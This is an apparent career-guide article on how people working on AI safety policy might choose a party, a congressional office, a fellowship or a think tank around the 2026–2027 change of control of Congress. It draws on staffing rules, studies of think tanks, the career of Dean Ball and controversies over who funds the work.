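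The next consideration is the member's committees, since even an aide in a personal office can draft hearing questions and markup amendments if the member sits on a relevant committee. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee both claim jurisdiction over AI. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Funding* (2025) lists $28.8 million for Energy and Commerce over 2025 and 2026 and $15.2 million for Science, so Energy and Commerce can afford many more staff. Armed Services and Appropriations are also worth considering. As 80,000 Hours points out, bills rarely pass on their own, and many policies become law as part of the annual defence and spending bills.

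How much another AI specialist would add to a party depends on how many it already has and on whether it holds power. Who holds power deserves less weight in a long career than it seems to just after an election. The House changed hands in the elections of 2010, 2018, 2022 and 2026, so an aide who stays for ten years will probably work in both the majority and the minority. Current control deserves more weight for someone who expects the main decisions about AI within three to five years, because only one or two Congresses may matter in that case.

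Suppose an engineer from a state with one senator from each party leans slightly right on taxes, has never donated to a candidate, and wants Congress to require outside testing of AI models. The engineer's views slightly favor working for a Republican, and home state doesn't help decide. If the Republican senator sits on the Commerce Committee and the Democrat deals mainly with farming, the engineer should try the Republican first, even though Democrats are about to control the agenda. If the committee seats were reversed, the engineer should try the Democrat first, unless the engineer's views on taxes were stronger.

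### Whether AI safety specialists add more in Republican offices

Some people who worry about AI risk argue that they would contribute more by working for Republicans, because fewer people there share their concern. The argument depends on who would otherwise get the job. A Democratic office that turns down one such applicant may well hire someone else who cares about AI risk, while a Republican office probably would not.

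The premise has some support. Many people in AI safety come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. In the movement's 2019 survey, 77% of respondents living in the US placed themselves on the left or centre left, 13% were libertarians, and just over 3% were on the right or centre right. The survey is old, measured political outlook rather than party affiliation, and covered many people with no interest in working for Congress. But respondents on the left outnumbered those on the right by more than 20 to 1, which is too large a gap for these limitations to explain.

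Suppose, hypothetically, that a Democratic office has a 50% chance of otherwise hiring somebody equally concerned about AI risk, and a Republican office has a 10% chance. If the two jobs are equally influential, taking the Democratic job adds 0.5 of a concerned staffer and taking the Republican one adds 0.9. The expected gain is each figure multiplied by the applicant's chance of getting and keeping the job. For a left-leaning applicant with a 40% chance among Democrats and a 15% chance among Republicans, that is 0.20 on the Democratic side and 0.135 on the Republican side. The Republican route has the higher expected gain only if the applicant's chance there is more than about 56% of their chance with Democrats, as it easily would be for a conservative.

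The calculation also assumes that some Republican office wants to hire such a person. Many Republicans in the NOTUS count were positive about AI, so specialists may be scarce partly because demand for them is low. An office that sees safety rules as a burden might hire an AI expert and then ask for a speech about reducing regulation. Members who work on cybersecurity or chip exports, and populists who distrust the large developers, are more promising employers.

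Sincerity also matters when choosing a party. A left-wing aide in a Republican office would spend much of the day writing arguments about taxes, immigration or abortion that they thought were wrong. One reply is that staff do this all the time. Roll Call reminded a reader that an aide's personal beliefs do not decide the boss's policies, least of all at junior levels. This is a fair defence of working for someone you partly disagree with, but not of pretending to agree, which deceives a member who relies on the aide's judgement.

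Pretending is also hard to keep up. The hours are long, and the job depends on colleagues' trust, so people who dislike the office tend to do it badly or leave. An old donation or a forgotten post could expose the pretense at any time, which would hurt other applicants as well as the staffer. If a Republican office discovered that its AI specialist was a concealed Democrat, it would be more suspicious of the next sincere conservative who applied with the same concerns.

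The scarcity argument is therefore a good reason for conservatives, and for people with no strong party preference, to try Republican offices first. Republican votes will still matter for most AI laws after January, and Republican administrations recruit from Republican staff. For a committed Democrat, the likely gain is too small to justify the deception.

### Fellowships and TechCongress

A placed fellowship lets someone try Congress before committing to a party for good. For January 2026, TechCongress sought up to 20 fellows, ten for Democratic offices and ten for Republican ones. Sixteen arrived, and TechCongress (2026) reported that equal numbers join each party's offices, which would mean eight each. The program offered fellows with two to six years' experience a stipend worth $73,500 a year to serve until October, and those with at least eight years' experience $96,750 to serve until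 December.

Fellows choose their offices after they arrive. They spend three weeks learning how Congress works, meet staff from interested offices at a reception, and then interview. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes this stage as driven mainly by the fellow. TechCongress arranges interviews with offices that have asked for a fellow, tries to set up others the fellow wants, and offers advice on the decision. Every fellow so far has found a place. Fellows are attractive to small offices because the host doesn't pay the stipend, although critics sometimes ask who funds it.

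The equal split between parties must limit some fellows' choice of office. With 16 fellows, a ninth could work in a Democratic office only if the split became uneven. TechCongress doesn't list party among its published selection criteria, so an applicant who would work for only one party should say so before accepting an offer.

A fellowship probably associates someone with a party less than a staff job does, because later employers can attribute the placement to technical expertise. Fellows who then take a permanent job with a member of Congress become associated with that member's party. TechCongress has placed more than 130 fellows, 35 of whom became full-time congressional staff. Among the most recent, one advises Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, on AI and export controls, and another covers emerging technology for Representative Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat.

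The 2027 fellows will choose their offices just after control of Congress changes, so those who join Republicans will start in the minority in both chambers. Applications for the 2027 class have closed. The next round opens in summer 2027, for fellowships starting in January 2028.

### How committee jobs change hands

Custom protects the minority party on House committees more than the written rules do. The minority may choose a third of a committee's first 30 professional staff, but it has no such right for any further posts (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Leaders of recent majorities have encouraged chairs to give the minority a third of all staff and resources. The two parties' leaders on the House Administration Committee, which handles committee budgets, broadly agree that a third should be the minimum.

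The Senate divides committee money, rather than posts, between the parties. During the 1990s most committees gave two-thirds to the majority and one-third to the minority, according to the Congressional Research Service. Since 2011 the party leaders have usually agreed to divide salary money in proportion to each party's Senate seats, with at least 40% for the minority. A further 10% goes to the chair for administration. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Expenditure Authorizations and Requirements for Senate Committees* (2025) reproduces the agreement, which the leaders must renew for each Congress.

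A hypothetical House committee has 60 posts, split two to one. Republicans hold 40 and Democrats 20 until 3 January 2027, when the numbers reverse. Democrats can then hire 20 people, and Republicans have to lose half their staff. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the same 60 posts. All the figures are illustrative, and the Senate rows assume equal salaries and leave out the chair's administrative money.

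| How the committee divides 60 posts | Majority | Minority | Posts that change party |
|---|---|---|---|
| House custom, two to one | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| House written guarantee alone | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Senate, at the 60–40 limit | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Senate, with seats divided 52–48 | 31 | 29 | 2 |

Committee jobs are therefore much safer in a closely divided Senate than in the House. A Senate aide whose party loses the majority loses influence over the agenda but will often keep the job. In the House, the same election result can remove half of a party's experts on a subject, and a committee may have had only two or three people who understood AI. There will be more openings than the table shows, because some of the 20 Democrats will move to better jobs and new chairs often bring people with them.

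The budget calendar spreads the hiring out. House committees can spend temporary funds from 3 January until 31 March, and the House did not adopt its last two-year committee budget until 24 March 2025. The current Senate budgets end on 28 February 2027. Chairs will fill the most urgent posts in January, but some may wait for a settled budget before filling others, so an applicant who hears nothing by February still has reason to keep trying.

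Staff in a personal office are more likely to leave Congress if their member retires or loses. Fong and colleagues studied elections from 2010 to 2018 and measured the share of each office's election-year staff who still worked anywhere in Congress at the end of the following year. In the typical office, that share was 68% if the member had been re-elected, 39% if the member had retired and 30% if the member had lost. Among members who won between 45% and 55% of the vote, defeat raised the odds that a staffer would leave Congress the next year by about 56%. After the Republican losses in November, many former staff will be competing for the same few openings and may do worse than the average.

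### What the Democratic agenda means for hiring

Democrats plan a long list of AI bills for 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report published three days after the election. The bills would protect consumers from electricity costs caused by data centres, require independent testing of advanced models, and clarify when developers are liable for harm. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate majority, named energy costs as a priority. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is preparing the bills on testing and liability. Zoe Lofgren of California, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, spoke of "responsible regulations" that would also encourage innovation.

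Few of these bills are likely to become law while Trump can veto them, since an override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats may try to attach some provisions to bills that Congress has to pass each year. But they can investigate without Trump's signature. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases of AI tools acting in ways their designers did not intend. From January, the same members will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas if the answers are poor.

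The first wave of hiring reflects this. Macagnone (2026) reported in *Now hiring* that the incoming majority needed more lawyers to investigate the Trump administration. Two weeks later, Newhouse (2026) described in *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs* how lawmakers and experts on Congress wanted people with agency experience, partly to improve oversight. Only a small share of those thousands of jobs will involve AI, but this is an unusually good time to apply for a former civil servant who tested models or wrote export controls. It may also be the first time they have had to choose a party.

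Technical applicants have a better pitch if they can name the hearing or bill they would help with than if they offer a general interest in AI safety. A committee that demands a developer's test results needs staff who can judge whether the tests were any good. Trahan's testing bill needs people who know what an outside evaluator can measure, and the liability bill needs lawyers who understand how companies train and deploy models. The data-centre bills need experts on electricity pricing, who may be easier to find.

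Republican committee offices will also need expertise but will have fewer people to supply it. In the 60-post example, 20 Republicans have to respond to the bills, hearings and letters that 40 Democrats produce. Republican members will still want amendments and questions for witnesses, and one AI specialist could handle the whole subject. That would give a junior person unusual responsibility, although most of the work would be responding to the Democrats' agenda.

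### Where displaced Republican staff can go

The executive branch is the obvious place for Republicans to look, because Trump's administration will be hiring political appointees until January 2029. The Democratic investigations should prompt some of that hiring. Agencies that receive subpoenas need people who know how committees choose witnesses, request documents and prepare questions, and former committee aides have done this work themselves. An AI specialist might look to the Commerce Department or the security agencies with duties under Trump's June order.

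AI companies and the firms that lobby for them face the same investigations and will want similar help, but working for a developer creates problems for someone who later wants to regulate the industry. State government is another option. 80,000 Hours considers state jobs generally less competitive than federal ones and names Texas and Florida among the five states where AI policy work could matter most. People can also work at think tanks while their party is out of power.

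Not everyone will find a job quickly through these routes. In early December, Welborn (2026) reported in *GOP Staffers at Holiday Parties Bemoan Slow Start to 2028* that Republican staff were complaining about a poor Washington job market and the slow start of presidential campaigns. Gossip from holiday parties is weak evidence about the job market, but it is consistent with an election that ended many Republican jobs at once. Someone starting out as a Republican in 2027 will compete with people who have years of experience, and may find a fellowship or a state job easier to get than a junior committee post.

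### What to learn while the job lasts

Economists distinguish general skills, which many employers will pay for, from firm-specific skills, which are useful mainly to the current employer. A congressional aide who expects to lose their job after the next election has a reason to build up general skills and neglect firm-specific ones. Fong and colleagues used this reasoning to find out which kind of skill congressional oversight is. They collected attendance records from 2011 to 2021 for free training sessions, lasting from one hour to two days, on how to investigate the executive branch.

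Staff treated oversight as a skill specific to Congress. By a rough count, offices whose member was staying sent 36% more people to the oversight training than offices whose member was in a final term. Comparing each member's office with itself over time showed a larger gap. An office sent 0.015 fewer people to each session during its member's final term, against an average of 0.025. Staff who showed an interest in the courses also stayed in Congress longer. But attending made no detectable difference compared with only applying, so the longer careers may reflect the kind of person who signs up.

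A member's final term seems to reduce attendance less when the member's party holds the White House. The reduction was about 0.007 people per session when it did and 0.022 when it did not, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.14). It would make sense if staff from the president's party can take their knowledge of oversight to an agency. If the difference is real, Republican aides have more reason than usual in 2027 to learn how investigations work, even in offices that look likely to close. For Democratic aides, that knowledge is useful inside Congress, where their own committees are recruiting investigators.

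The study covered only oversight training, and Fong and colleagues suggest that knowledge of a policy subject may be useful to a wider range of employers. Knowledge of AI almost certainly is, since companies, agencies and think tanks all pay for it. TechCongress estimates that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third join think tanks or other civil society groups, and a third return to industry, mostly in policy roles. An aide who knows both AI and congressional procedure is useful to a committee and can find work elsewhere if the member loses.

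## Choosing a think tank on the left, right or centre

A think tank job can keep people working on AI policy while their party is out of office, but others in Washington will associate them with the institution. Applicants need to find out both how close a think tank is to a party and what its staff think about AI, because party ties are a poor guide to views on AI.

### What a party gets from a think tank

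Political parties in most democracies control their own think tanks, often funded with public money. American parties rely instead on institutions funded by private donors. In Grossmann's *How think tanks drive polarization and policy* (2024), the political scientist E. J. Fagan explained that these donors tend to have strong views, so the think tanks try to change a party as well as serve it. In his dissertation, *Information Wars* (2020), Fagan called a think tank party-aligned if it employs a party's past or future officials, covers a broad range of the party's priorities, works mainly with that party and shares its network of donors. The four largest he identified were the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute on the Republican side, and the Center for American Progress and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities on the Democratic side.

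Fagan's main example of their work is the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. In the late 1980s Stuart Butler of Heritage commissioned a plan that required everyone to buy insurance and subsidised those who could not afford it. Republicans adopted it as an alternative to the Clinton administration's proposals, and Mitt Romney later used it in Massachusetts. Democrats at the Center for American Progress then developed a version their own party could support. When the Democrats lost their 60th Senate seat in 2010, analysts at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities wrote a memo with a 13-step plan for completing the legislation through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Heritage opposed the final law, although its analyst had designed the framework.

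Parties also want figures, and think tanks vary in how accurate theirs are. Fagan compared think tanks' estimates with those of neutral experts such as the Congressional Budget Office. Heritage and the Center for American Progress usually differed from the experts in the direction that suited their politics. In estimating the cost of one climate bill, Heritage assumed that wind and solar power would cost as much in 2020 as in 2010, so the prices it used were about eight times too high. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities never disagreed with the neutral experts in the cases Fagan checked, though it emphasised the effects that progressives care about. An analyst who wants to work with Democrats and keep a reputation for accurate numbers would have found the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities a much better employer than the Center for American Progress.

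In *Partisan Policy Networks*, Albert (2025) argues that partisan trust now counts for more in policymaking than a reputation for objectivity. His example is a Heritage database of 1,071 voter fraud cases from a period when Americans cast more than 3 billion votes in federal elections, or about one case for every 2.8 million votes. Conservatives still used the database to argue for tighter voting rules. Albert considers Brookings and the libertarian Cato Institute exceptions because both produce respected research and stay out of party work.

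Finally, think tanks supply people to administrations. Among the organisations Fagan compared, only Trump's own campaign had previously employed more of the first Trump administration's appointees than Heritage had. Before Obama took office, the Center for American Progress published a 665-page agenda covering 56 agencies, and many contributors later took jobs in the agencies they had written about. Heritage had done much the same for Ronald Reagan in 1980.

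### Do partisan think tanks make Congress more partisan?

Someone who wants both parties to support AI safety may worry that working at a partisan think tank would deepen the partisan divide. Fagan looked for a connection by comparing think tanks' activity between 1973 and 2016 with the gap between the average Republican and average Democratic voting records in Congress. He counted 856 appearances at hearings by witnesses from the four think tanks, collected 20,635 newspaper citations, and reconstructed Heritage's revenue back to its founding.

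Polarisation and Heritage's revenue rose together, with a correlation of 0.98. Any two things that grow steadily for forty years will be correlated, so Fagan removed the long-term trend from both. Heritage's revenue in one two-year Congress then accounted for 29% of the remaining variation in polarisation in the next, but polarisation did not significantly predict later revenue. The rate of think tank testimony accounted for 21% of the remaining variation in polarisation one Congress later, while newspaper citations had no convincing relationship with polarisation.

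This evidence is suggestive at best. It covers only 22 Congresses, and Fagan tried several measures and time lags, so one or two apparent relationships could be due to chance. In a later article, *Elite Polarization and Partisan Think Tanks* (2022), he concluded that think tanks are probably a means by which other forces polarise politics. Rich ideological donors would be one such force. A single analyst's choice of employer is unlikely to affect polarisation much.

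Fagan compared policy areas and found that the parties disagreed more on the issues that partisan think tanks worked on most, except foreign policy. In 2024 he listed science and technology among the subjects these think tanks largely ignored, which were also among the less polarised. But they now work on AI. Heritage has a Center for Technology and the Human Person, and the Center for American Progress publishes on state AI laws. If the pattern holds, AI will become more partisan as these institutions hire more people to work on it, although they may also be hiring because the parties already disagree.

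### Whom committees and think tanks cite

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026), a Northwestern University working paper, uses a much larger dataset to study who relies on think tanks. It covers about 2 million documents that 231 think tanks and 105 federal, state and city bodies published between 1998 and September 2021. The researchers traced citations between these documents and matched nearly a million further citations to scientific publications. When government bodies cited policy documents with no scientific references, they mostly cited other parts of government, but think tanks were the most common source of the cited documents that did draw on science.

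Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control, according to an analysis of 33,336 House and 15,816 Senate committee documents that allowed for subject and changes over time. The pattern was stronger in the House, where Democratic majorities also cited right-leaning think tanks less.

Think tanks mostly cite their own side. Left-leaning institutions cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning institutions cited one another a little more than twice as often as they cited the left. The left also grew more insular over the period, but the right did not. The left had more allies to cite, since Kim and colleagues classified 72 institutions as left-leaning and 49 as right-leaning, but that alone would not produce a tenfold gap.

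Scientific references were associated with less one-sided citation among right-leaning think tanks in all 16 policy areas studied. Among left-leaning ones, this held in only eight areas, though those eight contained about 80% of the citations. Both sides cited non-ideological institutions such as RAND more often, but did not cite each other much more.

This gives someone writing about AI a reason to build a paper on strong technical research, and perhaps to publish it at an institution not aligned with a party, but it doesn't prove that either would work. Less divisive subjects may attract more science, and a paper can be cited in order to criticise it. The data also end more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

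### Reading an institution's lean

Published labels are less reliable than checking a think tank's politics directly. Kim and colleagues classified think tanks by the positions they took on bills between 2005 and 2016, by membership of a conservative network of state think tanks, and by keywords in their mission statements. They classed the American Enterprise Institute as non-ideological, although Fagan treats it as one of the two main Republican think tanks. They placed Brookings on the left and, probably by mistake, placed the Rocky Mountain Institute, which promotes clean energy, on the right. An applicant can get a more reliable answer in an afternoon with five checks.

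| Check | Where to look | Sign of a party tie | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds it | Annual reports, donor lists, tax returns | Donors who also finance one party's candidates | Public tax returns usually leave out donors' names |
| Who invites its witnesses | Committee hearing pages | Invitations almost always from one party | A specialist may be one party's only option |
| Where its alumni go | Staff biographies, appointment announcements | Senior staff leave for one party's administrations | Founders may differ from current staff |
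| Whom it cites | Footnotes of its last five AI papers | Allies and its own authors | Some subjects have few researchers |
| What it refuses to say | A search for criticism of its own side | Silence when its party does something awkward | Staff may criticise the party only in private |

R Street, a free-market think tank, is a good case for checking two of these signs, where a think tank's staff testify and what they cite. Adam Thierer, one of its fellows, gave testimony on AI that the House Judiciary Committee posted while Republicans controlled it. The footnotes cite mostly deregulatory sources, including Thierer's own defence of a moratorium on state AI laws, an article on the legal limits of state AI policy, a piece from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a case for "strategic forbearance" from the Washington Legal Foundation. One hearing proves little, but an applicant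 who found the same pattern in four more would have a clear answer about where R Street leans.

Judging by its alumni, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a plausible route to a Democratic appointment, although Kim and colleagues classed it as non-ideological and much of its work on defence appeals to both parties. Its founders, Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, both left for senior posts in the Obama administration.

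The fifth check takes the longest because it means looking for something absent. A dispute that embarrassed the institution's own party is a good place to start. In 2026 the Pentagon clashed with the AI company Anthropic, whose contract barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. *Technology and the Human Person*, a Heritage paper (Swanson and Richards, 2026), points out that the department could have declined to work with Anthropic but went further and treated an American company as a hostile supply chain risk. The criticism is mild, but it shows that Heritage staff can question the Trump administration on AI in print.

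### Twelve institutions that work on AI

The table applies the checks to institutions an AI policy analyst is likely to consider. Five are missing from the Northwestern study, some because they are newer than its data.

| Institution | Label in the Northwestern study | Outlook and position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Not covered | Right-leaning and optimistic about technology; stresses national security and individual freedom |
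| Heritage Foundation | Right | Socially conservative; puts children and human dignity first; opposes a pause in AI development |
| Cato Institute | Right | Libertarian; sceptical of new regulation from either party |
| R Street Institute | Right | Free-market; its best-known AI fellow supports a moratorium on state laws |
| Abundance Institute | Not covered | Free-market; prefers light federal rules to state ones |
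| Center for American Progress | Left | Close to Democratic officeholders; defends state AI laws |
| Data & Society | Left | Studies how AI and data affect workers and communities |
| AI Now Institute | Not covered | Critical of the power of large AI companies; defends state AI laws |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Not covered | A Georgetown University centre that studies technology and national security |
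| CNAS | Non-ideological | Works on defence, including military AI and competition with China |
| RAND | Non-ideological | Does research for government agencies, including on AI security |
| Institute for Progress | Not covered | Works with both parties to speed up scientific and technological progress |

The right-leaning institutions disagree most clearly about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. At R Street, Thierer began promoting a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, the year before Congress considered one, arguing that conflicting state rules would hold back a national industry. At Heritage, Cochrane (2025) opposed the 2025 proposal in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, arguing that it would stop states from enforcing sensible safeguards just as AI began to disrupt American society.

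The disagreement continued after the Senate rejected the moratorium. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain state laws while it wrote a national framework. The following month, the Institute for Family Studies' *The White House is wrong* (2026) attacked Trump's order against state AI laws and accused the White House of breaking a promise to leave child safety rules alone. Americans for Prosperity starts from the costs of regulation to business, and the Institute for Family Studies starts from the safety of children. These priorities predict their positions better than the fact that both groups are conservative.

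Heritage's analyst, Cochrane, opposed the moratorium but would still have let Congress block many of the state rules that AI safety advocates wanted to protect, which someone worried about catastrophic risk could easily miss. Cochrane was willing to accept narrow federal limits on state bills that follow California and Colorado and impose "doomer AI standards" on the rest of the country. That label covers very different laws, since California's bills dealt with the most capable AI models and Colorado's with discrimination.

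Heritage's emphasis also varies by author. An undated commentary, *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, calls for federal standards before Congress considers any preemption. Swanson and Richards worry more about state legislatures, and warn that a patchwork of badly designed laws would end America's competitive edge. They reject both effective altruists, whom they call "secular doomers", and accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. They recommend "balanced, U.S.-sovereign safeguards", which could mean anything from voluntary testing to licensing, so a job applicant would learn more by asking which state laws Heritage would keep.

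Think tanks on the left oppose preemption of state AI laws but differ over what those laws are for. The Center for American Progress (2025) called preemption "a nightmare to craft and enforce". It reported that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on such laws, and expected similar proposals to return. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* urged legislators to keep resisting these proposals. Neither position requires any belief about whether AI could escape human control.

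AI Now's researchers have generally treated talk of human extinction as a distraction from the power that AI companies already hold over workers and the public. The Center for American Progress has more reason to take catastrophic risk seriously, because the Democrats it advises plan to require independent testing of advanced models, but it could decide that electricity bills and jobs win more votes. An applicant to either should ask whether they could publish a paper in favour of mandatory tests for loss of control, and who would have to approve it. Any objection at AI Now would probably be to the argument itself, while the Center for American Progress would more likely object to the timing.

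Institutions not aligned with a party give analysts more freedom to appear with either side. On 20 March 2026 the White House announced a national policy framework for AI. Helen Toner, then CSET's interim executive director, discussed it the next day with Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had drafted AI policy for Trump the year before (Frazier, Toner and Ball, *Scaling Laws Rapid Response Pod*, 2026). A Center for American Progress analyst could have accepted the same invitation, but Democratic colleagues might have questioned the decision.

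### Dean Ball's route through the White House

Ball's career is the best-documented recent example of a move from a right-leaning think tank into an AI job in government and back. He had worked for the Manhattan Institute, the Hoover Institution and the Mercatus Center, all of which Kim and colleagues class as right-leaning. At Mercatus he studied AI and built a readership for his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*. In mid-April 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser. His *Biography* describes him as the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, which Trump announced on 23 July. He had left by 11 August, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

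On the day Dean Ball announced he was leaving government, the Foundation for American Innovation, which he had worked with before, welcomed him back as a senior fellow (*Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow*, 2025). Less than four months in government had made him much more valuable to think tanks. In March 2026 the Heritage Foundation (2026) also appointed him a visiting fellow, and he said that the American right "must play a leading role" in deciding which values guide AI. He also had affiliations outside the right, teaching at Yale Law School and advising METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

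That June, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team working on policy and the company's internal governance. In *That Untravell'd World*, Ball said he would remain a nonresident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and that nobody at OpenAI would approve his writing in advance, with exceptions for lawsuits and confidential plans. He said he had always adjusted his public tone to his job. Washington insiders had told him he was unusually frank for a White House official, but he still wrote very differently once he was back at a think tank.

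Taking a partisan post exposed Ball to hostility. In August the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) gave him his own entry, listing his industry affiliation and his ties to Trump. The entry appeared a month after he joined OpenAI, so it is hard to know how much of the hostility was due to the White House job and how much to the company. Either would probably stop many Democrats from hiring him. He still criticised the industry while at OpenAI. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported a lecture in which he urged the audience not to accept that machines would inevitably replace people as the driving force in society.

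Few analysts should expect to repeat this. Ball had published for years on a subject that the new administration suddenly needed, and several institutions wanted him afterwards. Careers like his also get more publicity than those of people who took similar posts and then struggled to find work. Others can copy the order in which he did things. He wrote publicly about AI policy for a sympathetic institution before the job existed, so the people hiring could see what he would bring to it.

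### A Democratic route, and a nonpartisan one

Tom Daschle's career shows the same exchange on the Democratic side, though in health policy. After losing his Senate seat, he joined the Center for American Progress and spent much of the next four years there on a plan for health reform. He published it as a book, *Critical*, and Obama chose him as health secretary. The nomination failed. In Fagan's account, Daschle's side work for healthcare companies got him into trouble. Congress still passed a law much like the one he had proposed.

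Outside income is especially risky for people waiting for their party to return to power, because think tanks allow it but it may count against them at a later confirmation hearing. An AI analyst who advises a developer while at a think tank should expect the same questions Daschle faced.

A junior analyst has more to learn from the 665-page agenda for Obama. Its contributors each worked out what a particular agency should do in its first months, and this doubled as a job application to run or advise that agency. The wait for such a job can be long. John Podesta, a former chief of staff to President Clinton, founded the Center for American Progress in 2003, and its staff had no Democratic administration to join until 2009.

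Some Democratic appointees in AI came from nonpartisan institutions. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and left the following year to run RAND. He didn't need a party think tank to get either job. His expertise in technology and national security was scarce, and both employers could present him as a specialist. Being seen as a specialist may also make it easier for such a person to work with a future Republican administration.

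### When power changes hands

In January 2027, some influence in Congress will shift from right-leaning analysts to left-leaning ones. If the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, House committees will cite left-leaning think tanks more, and their new chairs will presumably invite more witnesses from them. An analyst at the Center for American Progress or AI Now could be helping to draft a bill within weeks. Right-leaning analysts will depend on invitations from the minority, which gets fewer witnesses.

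Appointments will favour the right while Trump is president, so a left-leaning analyst who wants one will have to wait at least two more years, or six if a Republican wins in 2028. The usual limit of one change of party also applies to think tanks, because a job at Heritage or the Center for American Progress signals a party almost as clearly as a job on Capitol Hill.

A party's victory does not help everyone on its side. People at the American Enterprise Institute told Fagan that they were no longer insiders among Republicans, after years in which the party had moved toward Trump and the institute had not. When the institute needed a new president, it chose an academic over someone closer to Trump, and it has since hired some Democrats. An analyst who joined in 2010 to influence Republican governments would have lost much of their access without changing employer or opinion. The same could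 happen in AI policy to an institution that ties itself to the technology investors around Trump if the party's populists win the next nomination, or to one tied to the populists if a candidate closer to the investors wins.

Nonpartisan analysts avoid most of these swings, but officials are less likely to call them first. Albert's point about partisan trust applies to them, because a committee chair who wants help with a difficult vote will often prefer an ally. CSET or RAND is usually the better choice for an analyst who has no strong party loyalty or whose main contribution is technical, since work done there can reach both parties and staff can still take a political appointment later.

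Someone who shares a party's views and wants to serve in its next administration should look for a think tank that is preparing a plan for 2029 and offer to write the part on AI. Heritage published Project 2025, its plan for a second Trump term, in April 2023, 19 months before the election. On the same schedule, plans for the next president would appear in April 2027, so think tanks may already be writing them.

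## Answering questions about who pays

Analysts at CSET and RAND avoid a party label, but critics can still assign them a side by asking who pays for their work. Much of the money for AI safety work in Washington comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It has given away $7 billion and is also a major funder of global health and animal welfare, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Many of its early staff sympathised with effective altruism, and Moskovitz gives heavily to Democrats, so opponents of AI regulation can call its grantees ideologues, Democrats or both.

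### Politico's reporting on congressional fellows

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows in 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

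Politico also documented ties between Open Philanthropy and AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy had also given CSET $97 million in two grants, almost all of CSET's funding.

The organisations' replies did not contradict any of this, but they disputed critics' inference that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from present harms and toward licensing, and that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. But Politico did not report that Open Philanthropy had instructed any fellow, or that any fellow had written part of a bill to benefit a funder. Its findings about the fellows' work were mixed.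 Two of them attended a closed Senate forum on AI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow worked on licensing. Young's fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mainly on a law about semiconductors and research.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing them. But in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written that the programme would look at applicants who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It added that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The wording about shared interests was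 missing from Horizon's own page by the time Politico looked. The 2022 document is good evidence that the programme's founders hoped to attract people with the funder's concerns, but much weaker evidence about the classes Horizon chose later.

An episode at RAND gave critics a better reason for suspicion. In April 2023, the month RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI risk, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another donor's network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said that the draft was not final and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. Both statements may be true, but the request for secrecy made an ordinary policy memo look improper.

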